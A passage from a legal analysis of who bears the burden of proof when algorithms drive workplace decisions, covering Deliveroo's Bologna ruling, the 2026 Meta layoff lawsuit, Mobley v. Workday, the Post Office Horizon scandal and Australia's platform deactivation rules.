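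Algorithms can make it harder to establish the trigger fact in a discrimination case. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out that people may never know that a system has disadvantaged them, and so may have no starting point for a claim. For example, a woman who never sees a job advert cannot compare herself with the men who saw it. Wachter and her colleagues propose a standard statistic that would compare a group's share of the people a system rejects with its share of those it accepts, after allowing for legitimate differences.

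A deactivated driver at least knows something has happened, so a presumption of innocence could have a much simpler trigger than the one in *Danfoss*, with no need for averages or a comparison group. It would also cover more people, including innocent workers dismissed because of a fraud flag that wrongly catches men and women at the same rate and so may not discriminate against either.

### Deliveroo's ranking system in Bologna

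On 31 December 2020 a labour court in Italy, the Tribunale di Bologna, applied a shifted burden of proof in a case about an algorithm. Three local unions had sued the delivery platform Deliveroo over its system for booking shifts. The system scored riders on reliability and on how often they worked at peak times, 8 to 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. The top 15% could book the following week's shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday, the next 25% from 3 p.m., and everyone else from 5 p.m. One rider, Antonio Prisco, testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the last.

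Riders lost reliability points if they booked a shift and did not log in from the right area within 15 minutes of its start. The system treated a rider who was on strike or ill the same as one who had simply not turned up. The unions argued that it therefore discriminated against strikers.

Under Italian discrimination law, a claimant must provide facts, including statistics, that allow the court to presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove there was none. The judge called this a partial reversal of the burden and noted that the EU's equality directives require national law to ease the claimant's task. The unions did not have to identify a rider who had lost shifts after a strike.

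The parties agreed on most of the facts, but disputed whether riders lost points for cancelling a shift less than 24 hours ahead. Deliveroo said they did not, but never explained exactly how it calculated the scores. The judge held that Deliveroo had to prove this because it was closest to the evidence. This is a general principle of Italian law and applies even where discrimination is not at issue.

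Other evidence besides Deliveroo's silence counted against it on this point. Deliveroo warned on its own website that late cancellations could lower a rider's statistics. Prisco testified that his reliability score had fallen from 86% to 81% for this reason, which moved him from the second group to the last. Even Deliveroo's witness, who at first denied any effect on reliability, accepted that late cancellation could affect the participation score.

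The burden of proof mattered more when the court considered whether Deliveroo could justify the system. The company had to show that its aim was legitimate and its methods appropriate and necessary. It argued mainly that the riders were self-employed, which the judge found too abstract to prove anything. Deliveroo's witness had also said that the company corrected scores after some accidents or app crashes, so it could evidently make exceptions and had chosen not to make them for strikes.

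The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the decision on its website. Deliveroo had already stopped using the rankings on 2 November, a few weeks before the final hearing. In *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, Lomas quotes the company's response that the judgment concerned a "historic optional booking model".

The ruling is good authority for holding an unexplained score against the company that produced it, but it came from a court of first instance in a summary procedure and concerned access to shifts, not dismissal. It also gives little help to a driver like Normandin, because a locked gate is unrelated to union activity, disability or any other ground that discrimination law protects.

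But discrimination law has an important advantage for workers with a protected ground. In *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, Purificato (2021) suggests that it may protect platform workers more effectively when their employment status is in dispute, because it also covers the self-employed. In *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, Carinci calls the bans on discrimination a powerful way to make employers reveal how their algorithms work, and discusses a second Italian case, decided in Palermo in November 2023.

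### Whether employers would choose explainable systems

Gaudio groups rules of this kind into three techniques. The first lets workers use access rights to gather evidence before they bring a claim. The second applies at trial, where the law can move some or all of the burden of proof to the employer, or presume facts in the employee's favour. The third gives judges broad powers to gather evidence themselves.

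The techniques are useful at different points in the same dispute. A driver could use an access request to obtain the login records and discover that the account had failed a face check. The judge could then order the platform to produce the photo. If the platform had deleted it, the burden of proof would determine who lost.

Gaudio argues that all three strongly encourage employers to use only systems whose decisions they can make transparent to employees and, at trial, to judges. He bases this prediction on legal analysis and offers no measurements of how employers have responded. The Bologna case fits the prediction only loosely. Deliveroo may have dropped its rankings because of the lawsuit, but it did so without explaining how they worked.

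The incentive grows with the number of workers who bring claims. Suppose the invented platform loses every case it cannot explain, at a cost of $7,200 each. It would lose about $2.1 million if all 288 drivers sued, but about $100,000 if only 5% did. An explainable system that cost an extra $500,000 a year would save money only if at least 70 of the 288 drivers would otherwise sue and win. That many successful claims would be more likely if unions sued on drivers' behalf, as Gaudio recommends.

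A platform might also meet the burden of proof without explaining its algorithm. If it has a clear photo of a stranger at the wheel, it can prove account sharing even if nobody understands the fraud score that led it to check. A presumption of innocence therefore encourages platforms to collect good evidence about individual drivers, but not necessarily to use explainable systems. Platforms face more pressure to explain their systems in cases like those in Denmark and Bologna, where the system itself was in dispute.

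Economic theory gives a more precise reason for putting the burden on the platform. Hyun Song Shin's *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994) models two parties with opposite interests who try to influence a decision-maker. They can withhold evidence but not forge it, and the decision-maker does not know what evidence they have. Shin found that the burden should fall more heavily on the party likely to be better informed, because that party's silence is more revealing.

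The invented figures illustrate this, leaving aside the platform's misleading evidence against honest drivers. The platform can prove its case against 80% of the 90 flagged cheats, and the tool can clear 30% of the 198 flagged honest drivers. That leaves 18 cheats and 139 honest drivers about whom neither side can prove anything. The chance that a driver in this remaining group cheated is only 11%, down from 31% before the hearing, so the court should find for the driver.

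If the figures were reversed, the burden should be on the driver. Suppose the platform could prove its case against only 30% of the cheats, while 80% of honest drivers could clear themselves. The cases in which neither side could prove anything would then involve 63 cheats and 40 honest drivers, so 61% of those drivers would be cheats. This might be true when a driver is accused of having no valid licence, since an honest driver can produce one. A presumption of innocence that covered every accusation would put the burden on the wrong side in such cases, though this would do little harm if the platform could easily check a public register.

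Shin's model supports Gaudio's case for shifting the burden where the employer is better informed. It does not show that employers would then improve their systems, because it takes each side's information as given, whereas a real platform decides which records to keep. If the invented platform kept such poor records that it could prove its case against only 10% of the cheats, the silent drivers would include 81 cheats and 139 honest drivers. The chance that a silent driver had cheated would be 37%, much higher than with good records.

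If a court only drew reasonable inferences from a platform's failure to produce evidence, it would treat a platform with poor records more leniently than one with good records. A fixed presumption avoids this because a platform that does not prove its case loses, whether it is hiding the evidence or never collected it.

### Ajunwa's proposal for employers that do not check

A legislature could also penalise an employer directly for failing to check its system. Ifeoma Ajunwa, an American law professor, has proposed such a rule for automated hiring, which she calls "discrimination per se". It resembles the rule in accident law that breaking a safety law, such as by running a red light, can itself establish negligence.

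Ajunwa's proposal concerns Title VII, the main American federal law against discrimination at work. If an employer failed to audit its hiring system for disparate impact (a neutral rule's disproportionate harm to one group) and correct what it found, a court would treat the failure as prima facie evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence is enough for the claimant to win unless the employer answers it. A rejected applicant would find it much easier to show that no audit existed than to show what the software did with an application.

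An employer may skip an audit because it is careless or short of money, so a missing audit does not necessarily show intent to discriminate. The employer could still rebut the evidence, but intent is a serious finding to infer from an omission. The rule could also encourage superficial audits if courts accepted any audit as a sufficient answer.

Adapting the idea to dismissals removes some of this difficulty, because the court would not have to presume anything about intent. The court could presume that a fraud flag was unreliable unless the platform had measured how often such flags were wrong. The invented platform could do this by thoroughly investigating 50 randomly chosen flagged drivers, and it would probably find that about 34 of them were honest.

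## Disputes in which the worker must prove the case

Without a presumption, a worker who cannot obtain the employer's evidence will usually lose, even if the judge thinks the complaint may be right. This has happened so far to a group of Meta employees, who could not show how the company chose them for layoff. It also happened, with far worse consequences, to people who ran British post offices and could not disprove the figures in the Post Office's accounting system.

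### The Meta layoffs

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the people selected for dismissal sued anonymously in a federal court in California. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, all had taken, requested or received approval for legally protected leave in the previous 24 months. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the case appears to be the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

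The plaintiffs say Meta scored and ranked them with several internal AI systems. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists an AI assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' messages and documents, dashboards showing how much each person used AI, and productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content and browser history. The plaintiffs allege that Meta did not pause these systems for people on leave. FindLaw reports that, according to the suit, scores in a performance programme called Checkpoint dropped sharply when people returned from leave.

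A system that counts total output could give workers lower ratings for taking leave. If two engineers each complete 50 tasks a week, but one takes 12 weeks of leave in a 26-week period, that engineer completes 700 tasks and the other 1,300. The system would rate the engineer who took leave 46% lower, although both worked equally fast. Dividing output by weeks worked would remove the difference. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one plaintiff alleges that her score fell because the system treated her leave as a gap instead of excluding it from the measurement period.

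Meta denies nearly all of this. Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, said in a written declaration that business leaders chose whom to lay off using criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills. She said AI had made none of the decisions and that leave and disability had played no part. The company also denies that it used employees' AI usage in layoff decisions or performance reviews.

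Doan's declaration does not rule out that leave affected the decision indirectly. A manager who chooses between two people by their past ratings has made the decision personally, but leave could have lowered one of those ratings. The plaintiffs would have to show that this happened, and Meta has the records.

### Employment at will

The plaintiffs had to allege discrimination because American law gives most employees no general right to a fair dismissal. Employment is normally "at will", so the employer can end it for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause, though union contracts and public employment often add protection.

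An inaccurate productivity score is not a forbidden reason for dismissal. If Meta's software had underrated an engineer who had never taken leave, that engineer would probably have no claim. The 26 plaintiffs could sue because federal and state laws protect family and medical leave, pregnancy and disability. All 21 claims in their complaint depend in some way on these protections.

To win, they need evidence of several facts, and Meta controls most of it:

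| Fact | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|
| When each person took leave | The employee and Meta |
| That the person's score fell afterwards | Meta, and the employee if the system displayed the score and the employee saved it |
| That the software treated leave as low output | Meta |
| That the people making the selections saw the scores, or reviews based on them | Meta |
| That they relied on them | Meta and the managers involved |
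| That Meta selected people who had taken leave at a higher rate than comparable colleagues | Meta |
| That the person would otherwise have kept the job | Mostly Meta |

The number of plaintiffs, 26, does not show whether Meta cut employees who had taken leave at a higher rate than others. Meta had about 80,000 employees. If 8,000 of them had taken leave, a neutral selection would have cut about 800 of those people, or 10%. If Meta had cut 1,200 of them, the rate would be 15%, against 9.4% for everyone else, and that difference would call for an explanation.

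American law already requires some disclosure of this kind for age. An employer that asks older workers in a group layoff to sign away age discrimination claims must list the job titles and ages of the people it selected and of those it kept. The law requires no such list for leave.

*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports one plaintiff's allegation that a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs. If he can prove the conversation, he may not need to know how any software worked.

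### Judge Orrick's refusal to block the layoffs

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused the plaintiffs' request for a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that would have stopped Meta from completing the layoffs on 22 July. Plaintiffs ordinarily have to show that they are likely to win and that without the order they would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right later. The judge must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Courts in California sometimes accept "serious questions" about the merits instead of likely success, but only if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiffs.

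Judge Orrick found that the case raised serious questions but that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that the judge observed "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He felt bound to accept Meta's account because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it.

They also failed to show that most of the harm was irreparable. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that the plaintiffs named five kinds of harm, and Orrick held that compensation or similar relief could make up for four of them, including the loss of health insurance and unvested shares. The fifth concerned the immigration status of four plaintiffs on visas sponsored by Meta, who had up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick thought this harm was probably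 irreparable and ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four.

Orrick said he might still grant a longer-lasting preliminary injunction if the plaintiffs found evidence about "whether and how AI was used in an improper manner". Their lawyers publicly asked current and former employees to come forward. But at a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get the injunction because the record still did not persuade him that they would probably succeed (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He suggested that they pursue their request for an independent audit in arbitration.

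None of this establishes whether Meta's software influenced the layoffs. Orrick decided that the plaintiffs had too little evidence for emergency relief. Meta's account had not yet been tested in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

### Arbitration

The Meta employees could not ask a court to decide their whole case because they had signed agreements to arbitrate as a condition of their jobs. According to *Wave of the Future* (2026), they have started proceedings with the American Arbitration Association. They came before Orrick under a narrow exception in their agreements for urgent court orders. Wiessner notes that companies and employees usually invoke this exception over stolen trade secrets or poached clients.

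A majority of American workers have signed agreements of this kind. Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than court, which may be true for a simple pay claim. Arbitration is poorly suited to disputes about algorithms, because the same system affects thousands of people but each has to bring an individual claim. The proceedings are also confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that someone who proved a system discriminatory would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". The next claimant might have to pay for the same statistical analysis again.

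### What would have helped the Meta employees

A self-monitoring tool could have helped prove the first two facts in the table. An employee who saved a dated copy of each score before and after leave could have proved how much the score had fallen. A note made on the day of a manager's warning would have been even more useful. But the tool would have had to run on the employee's own phone, since Meta allegedly collected data from work computers, and copying internal dashboards might have breached a confidentiality rule. The tool could not have shown what information people looked at when choosing whom to lay off, so it would probably not have changed Orrick's decision.

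A presumption of innocence at work, at least in its basic form, would not have applied either, because Meta says it was cutting jobs, not accusing anyone. The plaintiffs would have needed a rule about how employers select people for layoff. For example, a court could presume that leave counted against an employee if the employer scored the employee's output during the leave and later selected that person for layoff.

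Such a rule could have affected the first part of Orrick's test. The US Supreme Court held in 2006 that the burdens at this early stage follow the burdens at trial. If Meta had to prove that leave played no part, Orrick would have had to decide whether Meta was likely to prove this, and one untested declaration might not have been enough. If the rule shifted only the evidential burden, the declaration would probably have ended the rule's effect.

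Even the stronger rule would probably have blocked only the four visa holders' layoffs in July, because the other plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. It would matter to all 26 plaintiffs in arbitration, where the arbitrator must decide whether leave affected the selections. These are inferences from Orrick's reasons, since no court has applied such a rule to Meta.

Federal law already comes close to a presumption in favour of the worker in one situation. Under the rules on family and medical leave, an employer that refuses to take someone back after leave must show that the person would have lost the job anyway. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the employer bears the burden of proving this. That could help plaintiffs whom Meta dismissed while they were on leave, but it is less clear whether it helps those who had returned months earlier.

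### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to manage recruitment. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for many jobs through the software, and others joined him. They allege its AI tools screen out applicants who are Black, female, disabled or over 40. Workday says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

The Workday case is about hiring, but it shows how far a claim over an algorithm can get when arbitration does not stop it. Workday's customers may have arbitration agreements with their employees, but Workday has none with those customers' job applicants. The plaintiffs could therefore sue Workday in open court and seek to represent others.

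In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of a large group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her reasoning that shared evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged people over 40, even if employers weighed its recommendations differently. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs (2026), say the court authorised a notice to potential members, who had until 7 March 2026 to join. According to HR Dive, Lin also held that job applicants as well as employees can claim that a neutral practice harms older people.

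On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed most of the newer claims to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that one concerns "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment history. This resembles the Meta complaint, because a computer may record cancer treatment only as a gap. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal on the age question before the case ended. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

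*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May 2026 in which a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs suing Workday two important sets of records. The judge treated Workday's bias tests as confidential legal advice because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. Workday also did not have to produce the applicants' data because it belonged to the employers that used the software, although some of those employers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

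The judge ordered Workday to hand over diversity reports about its own staff because the company uses the same tools itself. One of these, the EEO-1 report, counts employees by job category, race and sex but not by age, so it is little help with the age claim.

The plaintiffs had difficulties besides secrecy. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". A presumption is easier to justify when a worker cannot get evidence than when the worker's lawyer did not ask for it.

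The May order also shows a weakness in proposals, such as Ajunwa's, that would penalise employers for failing to audit their systems. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but it can withhold the results of the disputed tests from the people suing it. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend having lawyers direct such testing so that employers can withhold the results. A law that gave employers credit for an audit would therefore have to make them disclose its results.

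Under current law, missing records can sometimes count against the employer. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns companies that if they don't keep data on how their hiring affects different groups, a plaintiff or an enforcement agency may be able to infer a harmful effect. A court could accept this inference but would not have to.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

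English courts applied a presumption that favoured the owner of the computer. In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed contractors known as subpostmasters ran most of the branches. If a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt, and suspended or dismissed many of the subpostmasters involved. It also prosecuted hundreds of people itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that the Post Office and other prosecutors based on Horizon data.

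Before 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. The courts then returned to an older rule of presuming that a mechanical device had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not. They had previously applied this rule to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights.

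In theory, the rule placed only an evidential burden on the defendant. Once a subpostmaster produced some evidence of a fault, the prosecution had to prove that Horizon was reliable. But Fujitsu held the log of known errors, and a subpostmaster who said the computer must be wrong could rarely point to a particular bug.

Another rule worked against Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington. He says he called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he defended himself without a lawyer. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove that they were wrong. He could not, and the judge concluded that the shortfall was "real, not illusory". Castleton also became liable for the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

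A subpostmaster's signature on the accounts was poor evidence of agreement, because Horizon had no button for disputing a figure and subpostmasters had to accept their accounts in some form before they could carry on trading.

### The 2019 judgment

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a case against the Post Office. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that their contracts did not make them liable for every shortfall that Horizon showed. In December he found that the original version of the system, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its replacement, though better, still had many faults. Bugs in both had created false shortfalls many times. Fraser compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's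 knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

One Horizon bug affected subpostmasters who took cash to small outlying branches. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded the delivery of £8,000. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, a false shortfall of £24,000. Counting the cash could not expose the mistake, because the error was in Horizon's records.

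Even if such errors were extremely rare, as the Post Office argued, they could still ruin many people. If 12,000 branches each closed their accounts once a month, and a bug created a false shortfall in one account in 2,000, Horizon would be right 99.95% of the time and still produce 72 false debts a year. A court would see those 72 cases far more often than the accounts that balanced.

The presumption's own share of the injustice is less certain. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose its problems. The court said that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating any shortfall Horizon showed as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. Many defendants had pleaded guilty, so no judge had to rule on whether the computer was reliable. The presumption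 made it easier for the Post Office to withhold evidence, but honest disclosure would have prevented many of the convictions even with the presumption.

### Reform of the presumption

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024, but that law did not alter the rule about computers. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the rule in criminal cases, and the consultation closed that April. It did not cover civil cases such as Castleton's, so any change that resulted would not directly help a contractor fighting a debt or a dismissal. Parliament may have changed the rule since, so a person facing computer evidence would need to check the current law.

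A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had already suggested a practical alternative in 2020. A party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults and how its operator managed them. If the disclosure raised real doubts, that party would have to prove that the record was reliable. This would avoid a long argument about every email and till receipt, which the Law Commission had originally worried about.

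### Why Horizon differs from a scoring system

Horizon was meant to record facts, such as whether a branch had received £8,000 or £32,000, so if it showed the wrong figure, it was broken. A scoring system makes estimates, such as how productive a person is or how likely a driver is to be cheating. It can work exactly as its designers intended and still be wrong about an individual.

The presumption that computers work properly is therefore almost irrelevant to the Meta case, and repealing it would not help the plaintiffs. They could accept that Meta's software counted every keystroke correctly, because their complaint is that an accurate count for someone on leave is close to zero. They need to know what the score measured and what Meta used it for.

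Some dismissals involve both an inaccurate record and a mistaken inference from it. A software fault may cause a platform to record a driver's login in the wrong city, and a model working as designed may then give the driver a high fraud score. The driver would first have to challenge the record, and a log of the phone's location would help. If the record were accurate, the driver would need the model's error rate instead.

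### What would have helped the subpostmasters

A self-monitoring tool would have been more useful against Horizon than against Meta, because subpostmasters handled the cash themselves. A receipt for a single delivery of £8,000 would have exposed the Dalmellington error. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double on her screen as she followed the helpline's instructions. A video of that screen would have been evidence of a fault, which was enough to rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly. But many bugs were invisible to subpostmasters, and keeping an independent record of every stamp, pension and bill payment would have meant doing the branch's accounts twice.

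Subpostmasters achieved more by pooling their experiences. The Post Office told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Bates and others formed a campaign group the same year. Nobody could identify a bug from the stories, but they showed that the Post Office's answer was false and helped to bring together the people who later sued. The claimants still needed ten years and a very expensive case to obtain a judgment. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on legal and funding costs.

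A presumption for the worker could have helped Castleton earlier, when the Post Office first demanded the money. If the Post Office had needed to prove a real loss before it could collect a debt or end a contract, he would not have had to find the fault himself. The rule would have had to require evidence beyond Horizon's own figure, because otherwise the Post Office could have met its burden by printing out the same account.

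The criminal cases show that the presumption may not be enough on its own. Every defendant was already presumed innocent, and the prosecution had to meet the criminal standard of proof. Hamilton was charged with theft, but pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop the theft charge. She needed Fujitsu's error log when she was deciding how to plead. A stronger presumption at trial would not have helped her, because her case never went to trial.

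## Disputes in which the platform must produce its reasons

Since 26 February 2025, drivers and couriers in Australia who lose access to an app have been able to challenge the platform before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The Commission can order the platform to restore the account and pay for the lost work. The platform has to bring evidence of what it says the worker did, whereas the Meta employees and the subpostmasters had to find the fault in systems they could not inspect. However, a platform can avoid much of this duty by following the right procedure.

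### Who can apply

The law covers self-employed workers who are "employee-like". HR Legal (2025), a law firm, explains that they must meet at least two of three conditions: low bargaining power, low pay and little control over the work. They must also earn less than a threshold, which was A$183,100 a year in late 2025.

Workers must have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months. Under the Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024*, known as the Deactivation Code, an average of 60 hours of paid work a month or paid work on an average of three days a week is enough. Time spent waiting for jobs does not count. A driver who is logged in for 90 hours a month but has paid work for only 50 of them would fail the hours test, but could still qualify by doing paid work on enough days.

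A long holiday does not necessarily end the protection. Uber argued that a driver named Bhadaliya did not qualify because he had spent almost nine weeks in India just before it deactivated him in February 2026. HCAMag's *Uber loses battle over driver's nine-week overseas break* reports that he had still averaged 69.43 hours a month and 4.46 days a week over the six months. An Amazon Flex driver, however, failed the six-month test, and the Commission dismissed her claim, according to *Application by the Applicant* (2026) on Fair Work Mate, a website that summarises Commission decisions.

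Workers have 21 days to apply after the deactivation takes effect, and the Commission extends this only in exceptional circumstances. The starting date can be unclear. In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), Amazon suspended a driver on 7 April, sent a final notice on 8 April and confirmed its decision on 9 April. The Commission counted from 9 April and accepted his late application. A suspension can itself be a deactivation, so it is safest to count the 21 days from the first day without access.

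### What the platform must do before a deactivation

The Code sets out a procedure for deactivations that concern a worker's conduct or ability to do the work:

1. The platform warns the worker in writing, gives its reason and allows a reasonable time to put the problem right.
2. If the problem continues or another arises, the platform sends a preliminary deactivation notice, with enough detail for a reasonable person to understand the accusation.
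3. The worker can reply and ask to speak to someone from the platform. A friend or union official can help, but a lawyer cannot act for the worker at this stage.
4. A person at the platform considers the reply and makes any further inquiries that it reasonably calls for.
5. The platform may end the worker's access only for a valid reason that it believes, on reasonable grounds, it has established. It must then state that reason in a final notice.

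In urgent cases, such as fraud or a danger to passengers, a platform can skip the warning and suspend the worker before sending the preliminary notice. A single complaint may justify this. The procedure does not apply at all to serious misconduct, but a platform that relies on this exception must prove the misconduct if the worker challenges it.

These steps give the worker reasons, a hearing and a responsible person, which is much of what a presumption of dignity would require, but they do not give the worker the platform's records. Platforms need to keep only the data and records of their decisions that they consider reasonably necessary to show they followed the Code. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) describes the aim as a fair procedure that still gives platforms "appropriate discretion" to run their businesses efficiently and safely.

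The original Code applied to deactivations in 2025. On 11 June 2026 the government registered the *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Amendment Instrument 2026*, so workers deactivated since then will need to check which version applied on the day they were deactivated.

### Who has to prove what

Australian law does not presume that the worker is innocent. The worker brings the claim and gets a remedy only if the Commission is satisfied that the platform deactivated the worker, that the deactivation was unfair, and that it did not comply with the Code. The sections that set out these conditions do not assign the burden of proof. In September 2025 a Full Bench of three Commission members answered most of the question of who must prove what in *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a case against Uber's Australian company, by borrowing principles from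 ordinary dismissal law.

The platform has to prove the conduct it relies on. The Commission decides for itself whether that conduct more likely than not took place, so the platform's reasonable belief that it did is not enough. The Full Bench called this an "evidentiary onus", but it works like a burden of persuasion, because the allegation is not proved if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the Australian *Briginshaw* standard, named after a 1938 case, serious allegations also need stronger evidence. The standard of proof is still more likely than not, but the Commission should not lightly find a serious allegation proved.

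The Commission has to consider whether there was a valid reason, whether the platform followed the relevant procedure, and anything else it thinks relevant, so a worker does not automatically win if the platform fails to prove the conduct.

Platforms can also win without proving the conduct. A deactivation that complied with the Code is not unfair, and the Code requires only reasonable grounds to believe the conduct happened. Suppose a passenger says a driver swore at her, the driver denies it, and nobody recorded the trip. If the platform followed every step and had reasonable grounds to believe her, it wins even if the Commission cannot tell who is right. But it has to prove that the driver swore if it ignored his request for a discussion.

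| Did the platform follow the Code? | Did it prove the conduct? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Platform wins |
| Yes | No | Platform wins |
| No | Yes, and it was serious misconduct | Platform wins |
| No | Yes, but it was less serious | Commission weighs the reason against the faulty procedure |
| No | No | Worker will usually win |

The second row resembles the British test of reasonable belief. A presumption of innocence at work would give the opposite result.

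Another part of the Code favours the platform even more. It applies when a customer's complaint would justify deactivation if true, and the worker either does not reply to the preliminary notice or gives too little information to address the complaint. If the platform then ends the worker's access, the Code treats the platform as having a valid reason established on reasonable grounds. This is close to a presumption of guilt that the worker can rebut with an adequate reply.

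Self-monitoring is therefore useful early in an Australian dispute. A driver can answer the complaint with dashcam footage, but a denial alone may not satisfy the rule. However, the platform may withhold information about a person if it reasonably believes disclosure could put that person at risk. If the driver then cannot tell which trip the complaint concerns, they may not know which footage to send.

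It seems the platform must also show that it followed the Code. In the Hotak case, Uber accepted that it had an evidential burden on this point, and the Full Bench agreed that Uber could not meet it. Because Uber conceded that it had the burden, the decision is weaker authority than if the issue had been fully argued.

### Hotak's claim against Uber

At about 11 p.m. on 24 March 2025, Mohammad Shareef Hotak picked up three passengers in central Adelaide. The rider later told Uber that Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat. Hotak denied having a weapon. He said he had told them to stop using drugs in his car and get out, and that they then attacked him from behind. He called the emergency number immediately and reported the attack at a police station.

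Uber suspended his account the same day. It sent a preliminary notice on 29 March, and Hotak replied within hours. On 8 April Uber ended his access and told him the decision was final. He had driven for Uber for about four and a half years, completed more than 6,000 trips and had a rating of 4.99 out of 5.

Hotak took his case to the Commission with the help of the Transport Workers' Union. On 19 May, just before filing its response, Uber restored his account. It called no witnesses at the hearing in September and conceded that it could not show the deactivation was fair. It also admitted that it had not made anyone available for the discussion the Code requires. Hotak gave evidence that he had not done what the rider alleged, and Uber did not cross-examine him, so the Commission accepted his account.

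Uber argued that Hotak was driving again and was therefore no longer "deactivated". The Commission can order lost pay only together with a reactivation order, and the law forbids it to award compensation instead. Since there was nothing left to reactivate, Uber argued, Hotak could not get any money for the weeks without work.

The Full Bench disagreed, holding that a deactivation is a past event and does not have to continue until the hearing. Under the law, some suspensions of up to seven business days are not unfair. That exemption would be pointless if workers lost the right to claim as soon as a suspension ended. On Uber's reading, a platform could also leave a driver without work for months, restore the account the day before the ruling and owe nothing. The Full Bench warned that this would "risk incentivising tactical reinstatements".

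Restoring Hotak's access had not fully undone the harm either. Because of the gap in his work, he might no longer have had the six months of regular work needed for protection, so Uber could have deactivated him again before he regained it. There was also no evidence that his new contract had the same terms as the old one. The Commission therefore ordered Uber to reinstate his access and offer him his previous terms, and treated him as having worked regularly between 24 March and 19 May. Uber would risk a financial penalty if it disobeyed.

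Hotak did not get everything he asked for. He wanted Uber to remove the bad reviews from that night and treat the allegations as false. The Commission said it had no power to order this, because he would have had those reviews even if Uber had never deactivated him. His back pay covered the period from 8 April to 19 May but not the 15 days of suspension before it. The Commission also deducted costs he had avoided, such as fuel and Uber's fees, whereas the formula in Washington State does not deduct them. It did not deduct his wages from a second job as a security guard, because he would have done that job anyway.

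The case is strong authority that a platform cannot defeat a claim by restoring the account. It is less useful as a test of proof, because only one side gave evidence about what happened in the car. In a later Uber case, summarised by Fair Work Mate, the company argued that a driver had behaved inappropriately. The Commissioner was not satisfied that this was more likely than not and ordered reactivation.

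### Bandameeda's claim against Amazon

Gopal Bandameeda delivered for Amazon Flex, the programme that dismissed Stephen Normandin in Arizona. Bandameeda had made about 22,000 deliveries, and Amazon's software gave him its highest rating, "Fantastic".

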